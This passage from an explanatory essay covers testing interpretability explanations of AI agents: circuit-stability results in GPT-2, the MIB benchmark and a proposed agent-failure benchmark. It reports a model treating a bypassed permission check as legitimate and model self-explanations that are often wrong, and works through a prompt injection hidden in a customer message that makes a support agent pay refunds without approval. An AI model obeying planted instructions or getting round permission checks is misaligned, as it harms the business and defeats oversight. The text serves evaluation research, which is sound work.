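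The predictors could read activations but not change them, because an intervention might have revealed the answer. The result therefore isn't evidence against steering or activation patching.

In a blog post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a finding from Anthropic's investigations of its own agents, that a model viewed getting around a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it viewed getting around it as illegitimate, which is a prediction about a changed situation. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive, and note that most such case studies never compare the tool's results with those of someone who has only read the transcript. That comparison would take little effort, and it's hard to see a good reason to leave it out.

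Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the pipeline's explanations, the models' accounts of their own behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the accounts were confident, specific and often wrong. A simulatability score therefore depends on who does the predicting, and a tool that seems useful when tested with a small model may mislead an experienced engineer.

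### Would another analyst reach the same explanation?

A third kind of test repeats the analysis with different but reasonable settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this for circuits in GPT-2 small, using the puzzle about Mary and John. The motive was legal, since if a company files a circuit as evidence of how its system decides, a second auditor with the same tool ought to find a compatible one.

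Mahale varied seven choices: how to score connections, what to replace a removed connection with, how to make the corrupted input, how to measure performance, where to set the threshold for inclusion, how to word the prompt, and which prompts to sample. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and whether few or many components were involved.

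The flip rate is the chance that two combinations lead to different statements. If n_c combinations lead to statement c, and N is the total,

F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

| Held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| How to measure performance | 59.4% |
| Size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| Size of the circuit, with statements about layers only | 27.1% |

The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that many components took part, mostly in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that few components took part, mostly in late layers. Mahale calls these contradictory, but they could describe a large circuit and a small one inside it, if the few strongest connections are near the output. The table supports this reading, since most of the disagreement disappears when the circuits are the same size.

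The remaining disagreement is serious. The 27.5% is an average over sizes, and it is low partly because circuits at the two largest sizes always gave the same statement. At every size up to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. The circuits do contain information, because random circuits of matching sizes disagreed more often, at 42.3% with size held fixed. Mahale tested one small model on one task and had not yet run a planned replication on a second model.

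Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses supports it. Even the loosest standard in the study was 80%, about twice the share that supported the most common statement.

The same test would suit explanations of runs, where an analyst has at least as many choices, including whether to redraw an action or edit the history, how many reruns to do, how large an effect must be to count, and what to write in place of a deleted sentence. These choices can change the answer. For example, two rules for finding the decisive step disagreed on most of Mahale's artificial runs. But agreement isn't enough, because, as Mahale notes, perfectly stable evidence can still track the wrong thing. If every analyst blamed the last step, they would agree but often be wrong.

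### From MIB to a benchmark for agents

Single-pass methods already have shared benchmarks. MIB covers four tasks, such as two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and supplies fixed pairs of original and changed inputs so that everyone patches between the same two prompts. Its first part tests circuits. If m is the gap between the scores of the two competing answers, the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

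f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where ∅ is the network with every component disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the network's preference. Mueller and colleagues compute f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that a method gets credit for finding small circuits that work.

The second part tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside the network. To add 17 and 25, for example, the model should carry a one. The researcher replaces the features that supposedly represent the carry with their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If those are the right features, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. SAE features did no better than the network's individual neurons, and a method trained with knowledge of the variable did best. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), later entries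 improved on both parts, and those for circuits did so partly by combining several methods.

These scores apply to computations with short answers and carefully matched inputs. The second part also discards every example the model gets wrong, but explanations of agents are mostly about failures.

A benchmark for agents would first have to specify an environment that anyone can restore to its exact state at any step, with harmless versions of the tools and a full record of what the scaffold put in each prompt. Environments for testing agents over several turns already exist, and *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to evaluate steering. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method slightly beat prompting at getting the agent to choose correctly between calling a tool, asking for missing information and declining (42.0% against 40.5%). It did worse once the interaction continued (16.3%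 against 24.5%), so a test that stopped after the first decision would have favoured the wrong method. But the benchmark measures whether steering controls an agent, and an intervention can control an agent even if nobody has explained why it misbehaved.

The benchmark would also have to define a distribution of runs that includes both successes and failures. Some should be runs where the agent resisted the trigger, and others runs where it failed without one. Otherwise a method could score well by always identifying whatever looks suspicious as the cause. Runs of different lengths, from several models and scaffolds, would show whether a method still works when the cause is thirty steps before the failure.

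Each planted failure needs a trigger, and the designers should measure its effect by running the agent many times with and without the trigger. They can't assume that a small change will cause the failure, because small changes usually didn't when Aghzal and colleagues tried to induce hallucinations. Some triggers should be in tool results or memory, and some should work only in combination. The designers should also add decoys, such as an angry customer, that look like causes but have no effect.

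Finally, there have to be criteria for scoring. For faithfulness, the benchmark could hold back a set of changes to each run and test whether an explanation improves predictions over the transcript alone. For completeness, it could adapt MIB's formula to failure rates:

completeness = (p − p_removed) / (p − p_ordinary)

Here p is the failure rate with the trigger, p_removed is the rate after removing everything the explanation names, and p_ordinary is the rate without the trigger. An explanation that names the whole prompt would also score about 1, so the score needs a penalty for length. The number of reruns is probably the main obstacle. A test with 200 tasks, ten changes to each task and 100 runs per change would need 200,000 runs.

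### Two explanations of the refund

Suppose the customer's message is angry as well as containing the buried instruction, and the agent's reasoning mentions that the customer is upset. Here are two explanations of the payment:

- **A.** The agent followed the instruction buried in the message, and the refund tool paid without requiring approval.
- **B.** The agent saw that the customer was upset and wanted to put things right.

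Explanation B sounds humane and sensible, and it matches the agent's own words. A verbalizer might also describe the activations at the message as concern for an unhappy customer. The explanations make different predictions, which the developer can test by running the agent 100 times on each version. The results below are invented, but the first two match the rates from earlier sections.

| Change | A predicts | B predicts | Refunds paid |
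|---|---|---|---|
| None | Many | Many | 89 |
| Delete the instruction, keep the angry tone | Few | Many | 5 |
| Keep the instruction, make the tone calm | Many | Few | 87 |
| Calm message, with the instruction in the order record | Many | Few | 84 |
| Require approval, which the shop refuses | None | No clear prediction | 0 |

Explanation A passes. Deleting the instruction brings the refund rate down to its ordinary level, so A's completeness is 1 even before the developer changes the tool. Explanation B fails because the anger didn't make the agent pay the refund, although everything B mentions may have been present in both the text and the network.

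The developer should also check that A doesn't depend on how the test was done, for instance by replacing the instruction with a harmless sentence of the same length instead of deleting it. If the developer redrew the agent's actions instead of editing the message, the test would single out the second call. That result is compatible with A, because it shows where the agent made the choice, while A explains what led to the choice.

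Explanation A doesn't explain why the model obeyed a stranger. One possible reason is that the network represented the instruction as coming from the shop. The changes in the table can't test this, because they alter only the text or the tools. A researcher would have to find a direction that represents "this comes from the shop", subtract it from the activations at the instruction without changing the words, and check whether refunds become rarer. As a control, subtracting a random direction of the same length should have little effect.
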